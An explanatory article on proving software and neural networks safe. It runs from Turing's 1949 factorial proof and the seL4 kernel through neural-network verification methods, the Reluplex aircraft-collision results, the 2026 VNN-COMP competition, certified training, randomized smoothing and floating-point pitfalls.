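# Proving that large neural networks are safe, and defining the harm they must avoid

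## What a proof of safety consists of

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a precisely stated property in every case the property covers. Engineers use it on computer chips, compilers, cryptographic code and the control software of aircraft and trains, where one rare fault can do great damage. Testing, the more common way to gain trust in software, checks only a sample of cases and reveals little about the rest.

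AI systems now advise patients, write software and operate equipment, and some researchers want proof that these systems are safe. Developers currently rely mostly on tests, in which they ask a model many questions, including hostile ones, and correct the bad answers they find. A proof would also cover questions that were not tested.

A proof of safety has four parts. The first is a mathematical description of the system. The second is a specification, which states exactly what property is to be proved and which inputs it covers. The third is a set of assumptions about the surroundings, for instance that the hardware works as its manual describes. The fourth is a derivation of the specification from the description and the assumptions, in steps small enough for a machine to check.

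### A program from 1949

One of the earliest program proofs is still a convenient example. *Checking a large routine* (Turing, 1949) showed how to prove that a program computes factorials correctly. The factorial of n, written n!, is the product 1 × 2 × … × n, and Turing's program finds it by addition alone. *A large routine* (Wiedijk, 2016) gives a version in C. The program keeps a running total u and a counter r, both starting at 1. In each round it adds r copies of u's current value to u, then raises r by one. It stops when r reaches n. For n = 4, u takes the values 1, 2, 6, 24.

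The specification is that for every whole number n from 1 upwards, the program stops and its result is n!. The proof relies on one assertion, that the total u equals r! at the start of every round, where r is the counter. This is true at the start of the first round, because 1 = 1!. If it is true at the start of some round, that round changes the total to r! + r × r! = (r + 1) × r! = (r + 1)!. The counter then becomes r + 1, so the assertion is true again. The counter must reach n, because n − r shrinks by one each round, and the total is then n!, so a few lines of algebra prove the specification for infinitely many inputs.

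They have also made an easily missed assumption about the surroundings, which is that the machine can store whole numbers of any size. Wiedijk argues that Turing had in mind the Manchester Mark 1, whose memory words hold 40 binary digits. The largest whole number that fits is about 1.1 trillion, and 15! is about 1.3 trillion. On that machine the program gives a wrong answer at n = 15, although the algebra contains no mistake, so the proof needs the added condition that n is at most 14.

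Suppose an engineer wants a tool that settles such questions automatically. A crude tool might run the program for n = 1 to 10 and print "proved" if all ten results are right. A method is sound if it never declares a false property proved, so this tool is unsound, because it would pass a program that goes wrong at 11. A better tool might track only the signs of the numbers and ignore their sizes. Since 1 is positive and sums of positive numbers are positive, it can prove for all n at once that the result is positive. But it can only return "unknown" on whether the result is even whenever n is at least 2, though this is true. The tool is therefore sound but not complete, since a complete method, given enough time, settles every property it is given. With only fourteen permitted inputs, running the program on all of them and comparing the results is both sound and complete. Such exhaustive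 checking is a proof, but it becomes impractical when there are many inputs.

A certificate is a record of a proof that a small trusted program can check. For the factorial program, it would contain the assertion u = r!, the shrinking quantity n − r, and the algebra. Someone has to think of the assertion, but checking it is routine. The person or program that finds a proof can therefore be unreliable, as long as the checker is reliable. Bowen's *The Impact of Alan Turing* includes extracts from Turing's paper that show he had already divided the work this way. The programmer supplies assertions about the states the machine can reach, and a separate checker, a person in Turing's paper but usually software today, verifies each assertion and confirms that the process ends.

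### From a disputed idea to a verified kernel

Turing's paper had little effect at the time. In the 1960s Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare developed what became the standard approach. Each piece of a program has a precondition (what must hold before it runs) and a postcondition (what will hold afterwards), and the proof of the whole program links these pieces together.

In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis began a long dispute by attacking program verification in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, retell it, simplify it and use it, which exposes errors. Proofs about programs never earn that trust, they said, because nobody will read anything so long and dull. They also pointed out that people start with an informal idea of what they want from a program, and that no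 formal argument can prove the specification matches it.

Machine checking has largely answered the complaint about readers, and the seL4 microkernel is the best evidence. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine everything else. A microkernel is a kernel cut down to the minimum. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code, apart from the start-up routines, do only what a formal specification allows. The proof ran to 200,000 lines, which Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, put at roughly 3,500 printed pages. That is too long to expect a referee to read, so the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL checked it. Isabelle can also export its proofs for a small independent checker to recheck.

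Designing and writing the kernel took Klein and colleagues 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, with 11 spent on seL4 itself and the rest on tools and methods that others could reuse. Most of the work was finding and proving more than 150 invariants, statements like Turing's u = r! that must hold throughout the kernel's operation. Ordinary use and an early port to other hardware had revealed 16 defects in the C code, and verification revealed another 144.

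The central result is functional correctness, which means that every step the C code can take corresponds to a step the specification permits, whatever the programs running on the kernel do, including malicious ones. The kernel therefore cannot crash or fall into an endless loop, as long as the assumptions hold. Later proofs extended the guarantee to the compiled machine code on some processors, and to security properties such as preventing one application from altering another's data without authorisation. By March 2026, the proofs had grown to well over a million lines but still applied only to configurations that use a single processor core (Heiser, 2026, *seL4*).

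seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what lies outside them:

- the few hundred lines of assembly code that handle entry to the kernel and direct access to hardware;
- about 1,200 lines of start-up code;
- the hardware itself, which must work as the formal model predicts;
- devices that can write to memory directly, which must be absent or well behaved;
- for the confidentiality proof, leaks through channels missing from the model, such as the timing of operations.

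The record since 2009 suggests that the line between what is proved and what is assumed is in the right place. In more than 15 years of use, the seL4 project reports no functional correctness defects in verified code, but it has found small defects in every class of unverified code, from the start-up routines to assumptions about hardware. CompCert, a C compiler with its own correctness proof, has a similar history. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how a tool that generates random test programs exposed faults in an unverified part of CompCert and in the model of the hardware.

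The other complaint from 1979 still stands. Klein and colleagues concede that their proof does not guarantee that the specification describes what users expect. Heiser argues that no proof could, because the expectation is informal. The team could still prove that the specification had particular desirable properties, including security. Specifications also differ greatly in how hard they are to write. Fisher and colleagues note that a compiler's correctness can be stated in one sentence (the output program must behave as the source program does), while nobody can state briefly what a correct microkernel does. They give this as one reason seL4 took so much more effort than CompCert.

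HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, put verified software on vehicles and hired professional attackers, the Red Team, to break in. At the start, the Red Team could take control of a small quadcopter in flight. Researchers then rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code, according to DARPA's *HACMS*, and the Red Team failed to break in during six weeks with full access to the source code. In the next phase, seL4 separated the flight-critical software from an ordinary Linux system that ran a camera application. The Red Team was given complete control of the Linux system and could destroy the camera application, but could not disturb the flight. DARPA later repeated the test on a Boeing helicopter in flight with two pilots aboard.

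These results are strong, but they concern particular properties. The researchers proved, for example, that the quadcopter discards any message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials, and that any valid message it receives eventually reaches the motor controller. The proofs did not cover jamming, physical tampering, or whether a valid command would injure somebody.

### What changes with a trained network

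A neural network is a long calculation built from simple steps. One unit takes several numbers, multiplies each by a fixed weight, adds the products and one more fixed number, and passes the sum through a simple operation, usually ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A unit with inputs x and y might compute ReLU(2x − 3y + 1), which gives 3 when x = 1 and y = 0, and 0 when x = 0 and y = 1. Many units side by side form a layer, and each layer works on the results of the layer before it.

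The weights and the added constants are the network's parameters. People choose the arrangement of layers, but a training program sets the parameters. It starts from random values, measures how far the network's results are from the desired ones on a batch of examples, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. Large language models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more.

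A language model applies such a network to text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list of perhaps 100,000. The network takes the tokens so far and computes, for each token on the list, the probability that it comes next. A short program picks one, usually with some randomness, appends it to the text and runs the network again. This repeats until the program picks a token that marks the end, so an answer of 200 tokens takes about 200 runs. Because of the randomness, the same question can get different answers. Checking every prompt is impossible, since there are about 10^100 possible prompts of just 20 tokens.

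For a large neural network, describing the system is the only part of the proof that takes almost no work, because the parameter file, the rules of arithmetic and the procedure for picking tokens together determine the probability of every token. The derivation is harder. Klein and colleagues could prove seL4 correct function by function because every function had a purpose that its author knew, and because they had designed the kernel to keep the invariants simple. One of the lessons Fisher and colleagues draw from eight verified systems is "Don't verify existing code artefacts". Verifiers of finished code have to work out the required properties from the program and its documentation, whereas people who write the code and the proof together can make choices that suit the proof.

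A trained network is an extreme case of a finished artefact. Nobody wrote its parameters, no documentation explains them, and there is no particular reason to expect that a given one has a purpose of its own. Researchers can recover some structure afterwards, but nobody put it there to make a proof easier. Updates are also hard to verify. One change to seL4 that touched less than 5% of the code took about a person-year to re-verify, because it broke invariants that much of the kernel relied on. Retraining a network can change all of its parameters at once.

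A proof of safety also needs a specification of what the system should do. seL4's abstract specification is 4,900 lines long, and people wrote it knowing what a kernel is for. Heiser reports that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size, which is a strong reason to keep specifications short. Language models usually have no such specification. Developers train them on examples largely because nobody can write down what a good answer to every question would be. Developers could usefully verify the fairly short program that carries out the model's multiplications and additions, but that would prove only that the arithmetic is right, not that the model gives good advice.

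AI may make proofs much cheaper to produce. David Dalrymple runs a programme on mathematical assurance at ARIA, a British research agency. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he cites HACMS as the precedent and expects AI to help verify software faster and at lower cost. Someone would still have to state what to prove.

A patient who takes a blood thinner, which makes blood clot less readily, is about to have a tooth extracted and asks an AI adviser whether to stop taking the drug first. Staying on it can mean more bleeding from the wound, while stopping can let a clot form, which can cause a stroke. The adviser writes a few sentences, and the patient reads them and acts. What would it mean to prove that the answer was harmless?

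## How a verifier proves something about a small network

The derivation is easiest to follow when the property is easy to specify, as in this example. The network has a single input x, which can be any number from −1 to 1. It has two hidden units, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and its output is their sum. The verifier must prove that the output never exceeds 1.5.

A person can see that this is true. When x is positive, the first unit outputs x and the second outputs zero. When x is negative, the first outputs zero and the second outputs −x. The output is therefore the absolute value of x, which is at most 1. A verifier, the program that searches for the proof, cannot try every number between −1 and 1, and it must use rules that also work on networks nobody can understand by inspection.

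Verifiers usually look for a counterexample, an input that breaks the property, as Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues explain in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*. Here, that would be an input for which the network's output is above 1.5. If the verifier can show that no counterexample exists, it has proved the property.

### Intervals, cases and lines

The method that needs the least computation is interval propagation, which carries lower and upper bounds through the network, layer by layer. To add two quantities, the verifier adds their lower bounds and their upper bounds. Multiplying by a negative weight swaps the bounds, and ReLU raises any negative bound to zero. For the unit ReLU(2x − 3y + 1), with x and y each between 0 and 1, 2x lies between 0 and 2 and −3y lies between −3 and 0. Adding these and the 1 gives a total between −2 and 3, so the unit's output lies between 0 and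 3.

In the two-unit network, x and −x both lie between −1 and 1, so each unit outputs a value between 0 and 1, and the sum lies between 0 and 2. Since 2 is more than 1.5, the verifier can only return "unknown". The bound is correct but loose, because the intervals don't record that both units receive the same x, and the output could reach 2 only if x were 1 in the first unit and −1 in the second. The intervals are an over-approximation, a simpler description that includes everything the real network can do, and usually more. Any property that holds for the over-approximation also holds for the network, so the method is sound, though not complete.

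The proof succeeds if the verifier splits the range at x = 0. For x from 0 to 1, the second unit is always zero, and interval arithmetic bounds the sum between 0 and 1. For x from −1 to 0, the first unit is always zero, and the sum again lies between 0 and 1. The two cases cover every permitted input, so the output never exceeds 1.5.

Splitting works because ReLU consists of two straight pieces, and the sign of a unit's input determines which one applies. If the sign is fixed for every unit, the network reduces to one linear formula, and finding its largest value is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) points out that the usual verification questions are all linear programs when a network has no ReLUs.

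Linear relaxation avoids splitting by replacing each ReLU with a straight line that lies above it. Suppose a unit's input z lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. The graph of ReLU runs flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then climbs to (u, u). A straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u) never drops below that graph, so

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l).

Both units of the example have l = −1 and u = 1. The formula gives (x + 1)/2 as the line above the first unit and (1 − x)/2 as the line above the second. Their sum is 1 for every x, which proves the property without splitting. This works where intervals failed because each line is still a formula in x, so the opposite effects of x on the two units cancel.

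A verifier also needs lines below ReLU, for properties that set a minimum and for units that later layers multiply by a negative weight. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is valid, but some give much better bounds than others. Suppose the verifier must prove that the output never falls below −0.5. With slope 1 for the first unit and slope 0 for the second, the lower bound is x, which can be as low as −1, so the proof fails. Using slope 1/2 for both gives a lower bound of x/2 − x/2 = 0, which proves the property.

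### Branch and bound

After a small change to the network, linear relaxation alone can no longer prove a true property. The changed network computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5). Its output is 0 for negative x, rises with x until it reaches 0.5, and stays there, so it never exceeds 0.6. To prove that limit, relaxation bounds the first unit from above by the line (x + 1)/2 and the second from below by the line α(x − 0.5). The best bound comes from α = 1/2, which makes the difference between the lines 0.75 for every x. Because 0.75 is greater than 0.6, the bound is too loose to prove the property.

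The verifier then splits on the sign of the first unit's input, x. If x is negative, both units output zero, and so does the network. If x is zero or more, the first unit outputs exactly x and the second outputs at least x − 0.5 (the lower bound with slope 1), so the network outputs at most x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. The output is below 0.6 in both cases, and the verifier had to split only one of the two units.

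This alternation is called branch and bound. The verifier relaxes the network and closes the case if the resulting bound proves the property. Otherwise it picks a ReLU that is still undecided, meaning that its input could have either sign, splits the case into one for each sign, and relaxes again. It continues until it has closed every case or found a counterexample. The method is complete because, at worst, the verifier splits every undecided ReLU, which leaves nothing to approximate.

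The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN, which won the field's 2026 competition, works this way. Its CROWN component starts at the output and substitutes backwards, replacing each ReLU with its upper or lower line, until it has bounded the output by a linear formula in the network's inputs. The formula's extreme value over a box of inputs is very easy to compute. The alphas are the adjustable slopes of the lower lines.

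The betas fix a problem that splitting exposes. Suppose the verifier is computing a lower bound on the original network's output in the case where x is zero or more. The first unit is exactly x and the second is at least zero, so the formula for the lower bound is x. But the backward substitution still takes the minimum over the whole input range and returns −1. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) corrected this by attaching a multiplier β to every split. Since x is not negative in this case, subtracting βx can only lower the formula, so the result is a valid lower bound for any β of zero or more. With β = 1, the formula becomes x − x = 0, which is the true minimum.

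Every permitted choice of alphas and betas gives a valid bound, so the verifier can adjust them with a few steps of gradient search, as in training a network, and stop at any point. A poor search wastes time but cannot produce a false proof. The verifier can also use the betas to identify cases that contain no inputs. In the modified network, the first unit cannot be off while the second is on, because x would have to be both below 0 and above 0.5. Raising the betas for that case lowers the upper bound without limit, so the verifier discards the case.

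Older branch-and-bound verifiers were slow because they solved a linear program for every case. Wang and colleagues compared the approaches on 100 properties of a small image classifier, allowing an hour for each. One of the older verifiers examined about 1,000 cases per property, took 2,368 seconds on average and ran out of time on 36 properties. The fastest version of Beta-CROWN examined about 208,000 cases per property, took 118 seconds and ran out of time on three. Some of the gain comes from graphics processors, which can bound many cases at once but are little help with linear programs. Later versions of the tool also use extra constraints that tighten the bounds and, for smaller networks, an exact solver that starts from CROWN's bounds, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

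### How many cases there can be

Each undecided ReLU can be on or off, so with n of them the verifier may have to check up to 2^n cases. That is 1,024 cases for ten undecided ReLUs and about 2 × 10^90 for three hundred.

Many combinations never occur, especially when the network has few inputs. A network divides its inputs into regions and follows a single linear formula within each one. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) use a known limit on the number of regions. With d inputs and k hidden layers of at most n units, the number grows no faster than n^(kd). For five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units, that is 50^30, or about 10^51, which is far below 2^300 but still too many to list. They also prove that, under a standard assumption about how hard logic problems are, no algorithm can do substantially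 better in the worst case than going through the regions one by one.

The best-known result on the difficulty of verification is in *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017). The paper argues that deciding whether some input to a given ReLU network satisfies a given list of linear conditions on the inputs and outputs is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a proposed solution is quick to check, and here checking takes one run of the network. It is NP-complete if it is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP. A fast method for all networks would therefore give fast methods for a huge range of scheduling, packing and logic problems. Researchers have searched for such methods for decades, and few expect one to exist.

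The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. In the puzzle called 3-SAT, every clause has the form "a or b or not c", and the task is to make each variable true or false so that all the clauses hold. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, so that "not c" becomes 1 − c. A clause with entries p, q and r then becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r),

which is 1 if at least one entry is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up its clauses, and the total equals the number of clauses only when they all hold. Anyone who could quickly decide whether the output can reach that number could quickly solve the puzzle.

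Each input must be 0 or 1, but the component that is supposed to keep inputs close to those values in the original proof also accepts 0.5. The two-unit network fixes this error by computing ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x), the distance between x and 0.5. For x between 0 and 1, this distance equals 0.5 only at x = 0 and x = 1. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) re-examined the claim and showed that the problem is hard even with one layer. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) supplied another missing step, a limit on how many digits a solution needs. Without such a limit, a solution might exist but be too long to check quickly.

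NP-completeness describes the worst case, so a method can still be fast on many networks. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) rules out one version of the idea that the hard networks are all contrived, with weights so finely tuned that any disturbance would make them easy. However, the 2026 competition included 100 networks built from 3-SAT puzzles with known answers, mainly to catch bugs in the verifiers, and four of the tools solved them all.

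A counterexample is a short certificate that the property fails, and anyone can check it by running the network on it. A certificate that no counterexample exists can be much longer, because it may have to record a bound for every case the verifier closed, and there may be millions.

### Reluplex and aircraft collision avoidance

Before 2017, specialised verifiers could handle only very small networks, such as those with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Katz and colleagues built Reluplex to verify networks with 300 ReLUs. It extends the simplex method, a classic algorithm for solving linear programs, by letting a ReLU's input and output temporarily violate the ReLU function and correcting these violations during the search.

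The equations in the Reluplex paper's worked example describe the same two-unit network as above. Reluplex must determine whether some x between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0.5 and 1. It starts with every quantity at 0. The output is too low, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5 and must then raise the first unit's result to 0.5 to make the sum correct. That unit's input is still 0, which violates the ReLU rule, so Reluplex raises both the input and x to 0.5. The second unit now has input −0.5 and result 0, which satisfies the rule. Reluplex has found a solution, x = 0.5, without splitting a ReLU. In the experiments, it split a ReLU only after five attempts to repair it, and splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest.

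The 300-ReLU networks came from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. An earlier design looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which was a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Its developers replaced the table with 45 small networks that together take up less than three megabytes. Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible pieces of advice, "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

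One of the ten properties is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and coming closer. The property applies when the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of dead ahead, and flying in almost exactly the opposite direction. The aircraft must also be flying at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more. Under those conditions, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. Katz and colleagues proved this for all 42 networks to which it applied. Together, the proofs took just under eight hours, or about 11 minutes each, and used about 52,000 splits.

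Other properties were harder. One concerned a distant and much slower intruder. Reluplex proved it for 41 of the 45 networks in about four and a half days, with 1.5 million splits, but ran out of time on the other four. Checking another property on a single network took 50 hours. Reluplex could not determine whether one of the networks ever advises a strong turn when the vertical separation is large. These times are long, but the numbers of splits are tiny compared with 2^300.

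Two of the properties were false. For one, Reluplex took 11 hours to find an input on which a network disagreed with the original table, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The other was a rule that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst option when the intruder is distant and slow, which 35 networks broke. The rule was at fault in this case, since the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, and the researchers later judged the behaviour acceptable.

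Reluplex was also not strictly sound. It used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, because exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower. It measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and corrected it when it grew too large. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this raises confidence in the result but does not guarantee that it is correct.

The same networks are now an easy test. Ladner and colleagues report that three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property in 2026, with a limit of 116 seconds per combination. The property holds in 139 of them. A deliberately simple tool that relaxes but never splits proved only 54 of those 139, which gives some idea of how much splitting contributes.

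Katz and colleagues could write their ten properties as inequalities because the inputs were physical quantities, in feet, radians and feet per second, and the outputs stood for specific manoeuvres. But none of the properties guarantees that the aircraft will miss each other. In the head-on case above, the gap closes in less than a second, so the proof rules out little more than an absurd piece of advice. Proving that following the advice prevents collisions would also require a mathematical description of how the two aircraft move.

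For many networks, even this kind of property can't be written down. No inequality on the brightness of pixels picks out the photographs that contain a pedestrian. Researchers who verify image classifiers therefore tend to prove local robustness, the property that small changes to one given example do not change the network's answer, because stating it requires only the example and a distance. Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness on one of the aircraft networks. For one example, the proof took about four hours when each input value could change by up to 0.1, and six seconds when the limit was 0.01.

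## How far these proofs have scaled, 2017 to 2026

In 2017, Reluplex took days to settle some questions about networks with 300 ReLUs. Most of the evidence on progress since then comes from the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), which began in 2020. The networks in the 2026 edition ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million.

### The 2026 competition

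Each instance in the competition consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Researchers and companies propose sets of related instances, called benchmarks, and the entrants vote on which ones go in the main track. In 2026 that track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, as Ladner and colleagues report, and a smaller track had another 245. The time limit was 20 seconds per instance for a small sentence classifier and averaged 20 minutes for the largest network. Eleven teams entered 13 tools. Two years earlier there were eight teams, according to *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* by Brix, Bak and colleagues. Most tools ran on a rented machine with one graphics processor and 24 GB of graphics memory.

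A tool gets 10 points for a correct answer, whether a proof or a counterexample, loses 150 points for a wrong one, and gets nothing if it runs out of time. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. On the sentence classifier, NeuralSAT gave 963 correct answers but scored zero because of 86 penalties.

The organisers usually don't know the right answers in advance. They check a reported counterexample, which the tool must supply, by running the network on it. But a tool can report a proof without supplying any evidence, and that answer stands unless a rival finds a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues list certificates for such proofs as a longer-term goal.

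Alpha-beta-CROWN won with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points, followed by Vibecheck with 2,279, PyRAT with 1,814 and NeuralSAT with 1,726. Alpha-beta-CROWN settled 3,164 instances, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Almost a third of all instances concern the sentence classifier, and without them Alpha-beta-CROWN's share falls to 91%.

Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It settled 3,108 instances with no penalties, while the winner had one. That penalty came on a benchmark where the designers had planted counterexamples that the usual searches tend to miss. Vibecheck's clean record there is reassuring, though it could still have made errors that nobody caught.

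The winner settled every instance on 13 of the 24 benchmarks, including those on aircraft collision avoidance and on wear in aircraft parts. It settled 80% and 89% of the instances on two sets of image classifiers, and 63% on a set deliberately weighted towards difficult robustness questions. On a benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers, it found counterexamples in 36 of the 45 instances, but no tool proved any property.

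### From 4,000 parameters to 138 million

The table gives the winner's results on five kinds of network.

| Network | Parameters | What could vary | Instances | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | about 4,000 | 30 numbers that represent a sentence | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 measurements | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
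| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 pixel values, each by up to 1/255 of its range | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 or 9,408 pixel values | 400 | 266 | 71 | 63 |
| VGG16 (image classifier) | 138 million | from one pixel to all 150,528 pixel values | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer instances, but there is reason to doubt this result. Ladner and colleagues warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers, because its designers removed the images for which they could find a counterexample. ACT also received ten penalties on other benchmarks.

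The competition added VGG16 in 2022, and four years later it was still the largest network included. The largest open language models have about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG16. At two bytes each, those parameters would take up 2,000 GB, over 80 times the graphics memory of the competition machine.

Memory is the easier problem to fix. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) computed bounds for a network with a single, very wide hidden layer and about a billion parameters. The parameters took up about 4 GB, but the calculation needed 27 GB. Dividing the work between two processors halved the memory each needed.

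### Why size is a poor measure

The vision transformers in the table are tiny next to VGG16 but much harder to verify. PyRAT proved 15 of the 18 properties of VGG16, but none of the 68 that the winner proved for an even smaller network, which has 275 parameters and controls a simulated drone. PyRAT had less than half a minute for each of the drone properties, compared with 20 minutes for VGG16, but the drone network is vastly smaller.

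Depth matters because the bounds get looser with each layer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give an example in which x and y each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes x + y and x − y, and the next adds the two results. The true answer is 2x, which lies between −2 and 2. Interval arithmetic gives −4 to 4 because it doesn't account for the y terms cancelling. If a network repeats this pair of layers ten times, the intervals end up 1,024 times too wide.

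Linear relaxation avoids this loss, but computing its bounds for every hidden layer takes more memory and communication. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried using intervals for some layers instead. Using them for two layers left the final bounds practically unchanged. With four, the bounds moved by between 2.5 and 5.6. With six, they moved by at least 750, which left them sound but far too loose to prove anything useful.

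Transformers, the design behind language models, add another difficulty. Their attention layers set how much each part of the input draws on every other part. An attention layer multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input, then applies softmax, which uses exponentials to turn the results into positive weights that add up to 1. Splitting turns a ReLU into straight lines, but products and exponentials stay curved however often the verifier splits. For x between 0 and 1, for example, the best straight line above x² is x, which is too high by 1/4 at the midpoint. Halving the range reduces the largest error to 1/16, and further splits shrink it but never to zero.

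The competition's vision transformers have only two or three layers and classify only about 60% of test images correctly. Their designers also replaced one standard operation with a simpler one.

The number of inputs that can vary often affects the difficulty of verification more than the number of parameters does. One benchmark includes networks with two inputs and up to 67 million parameters, many of them zero. Five tools settled all 32 instances. A verifier can cut the range of two inputs into small squares and bound the network's output on each, but with 3,072 inputs, halving every range just once would produce 2^3072 boxes.

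When two networks compute the same function, one can still be harder to verify than the other. A program called ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that more of its ReLUs are undecided but its outputs stay the same, which makes the same property harder to prove. Developers can also train a network to be easy to verify.

### The price of a provable network

Certified training reduces an upper bound on the worst error that any small change to an example could cause, rather than the error on the example itself. It computes this bound with a fast, sound method, so the parameters shift towards values for which the method gives tight bounds. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, note that plain interval arithmetic currently works best, although its bounds are loose.

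A network trained only on the worst-case bound tends to become a poor classifier. Developers therefore mix two quantities, for instance by minimising

α × (bound on the worst error) + (1 − α) × (error on the worst change an attack finds).

A larger α makes the network easier to verify and usually less accurate. Earlier papers had typically compared one hand-picked setting per method. Kaulen and colleagues tuned several methods across the whole range of trade-offs between the two and found that recent progress had been smaller than those papers suggested, especially when the permitted changes are large.

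Ladner and colleagues report results for six networks trained this way. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, one network classified 83.5% of the test images correctly. Alpha-beta-CROWN could prove for 66.0% of the test images that the answer was right and would stay right if each colour value shifted by up to 2 steps out of 255. For shifts of up to 8 steps, a network of the same design reached 57.2% accuracy and 35.5% provable accuracy. Conventionally trained networks classify well over 90% of these images correctly. Even with this loss of accuracy, about 5% of the 60,000 proof attempts on the six networks hit the 1,000-second time limit.

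Some designs build the guarantee into the network using a Lipschitz constant, a number K such that the output never changes by more than K times the change in the input. Suppose a classifier answers "cat" when its output is positive and "dog" when it is negative, and the output for some photograph is 0.6. If K is 1, no change to the photograph smaller than 0.6 can alter the answer, but if K is 10, the guarantee covers only changes smaller than 0.06. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid K for the whole network, but for an ordinary network the product is usually far too large to be useful.

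Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, kept K at 1 by using only operations that never increase the distance between two inputs. They left out attention, because its Lipschitz constant is hard to control, and mixed information across the image by shifting parts of it sideways. Their image classifiers have one to two billion parameters, about ten times as many as VGG16, while most earlier networks of this kind had at most 32 million. Checking a photograph takes little more than one run of the network. But the method works only for networks built this way, and it proves only that small changes to an image don't change the label.

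### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing can be applied to a classifier of any size or design, because it never looks inside the network. It adds random noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and takes the most common answer. The noise comes from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the network gives one answer with probability p, and p is more than one half, the majority answer cannot change as long as the input moves by less than

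σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the area to its left. The distance here is the straight-line distance over all input values together. When p is 0.5 the guaranteed distance is zero, and when p is 0.89 it is about 1.2σ.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the method estimates it from a sample. If 9,000 of 10,000 noisy copies get the same answer, then with 99.9% confidence p is at least 0.89 and the guaranteed distance is 1.2σ. An unlucky sample can therefore produce a false guarantee up to once in a thousand attempts. Hu and colleagues call such guarantees probabilistic, in contrast to the deterministic ones that Lipschitz constants provide.

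Each additional run extends the guarantee by less. If all the copies agree, the guaranteed distance is about 2.5σ with 1,000 runs, 3.2σ with 10,000 and 3.8σ with 100,000. More noise (a larger σ) also extends the guarantee, but it lowers accuracy by making the input harder to recognise. The guarantee applies only to the majority vote, so the deployed system must also run the network many times for each answer.

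### Exact arithmetic and real computers

Most verifiers treat networks as if they calculated with exact numbers, but computers use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps only a fixed number of digits. In the common single-precision format, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0, because 2^24 + 1 needs one more binary digit than the format has. Changing the order to 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 gives 1. Hardware that adds many numbers in parallel may change the order from one run to the next.

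A proof that assumes exact arithmetic can fail for the network as it runs. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found inputs that contradicted the claims of a complete verifier. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour in response. Every verifier they tested gave wrong results for these networks. Doing the verifier's own calculations exactly would not help, because the proof would still describe a different calculation from the one the computer performs when it runs the network.

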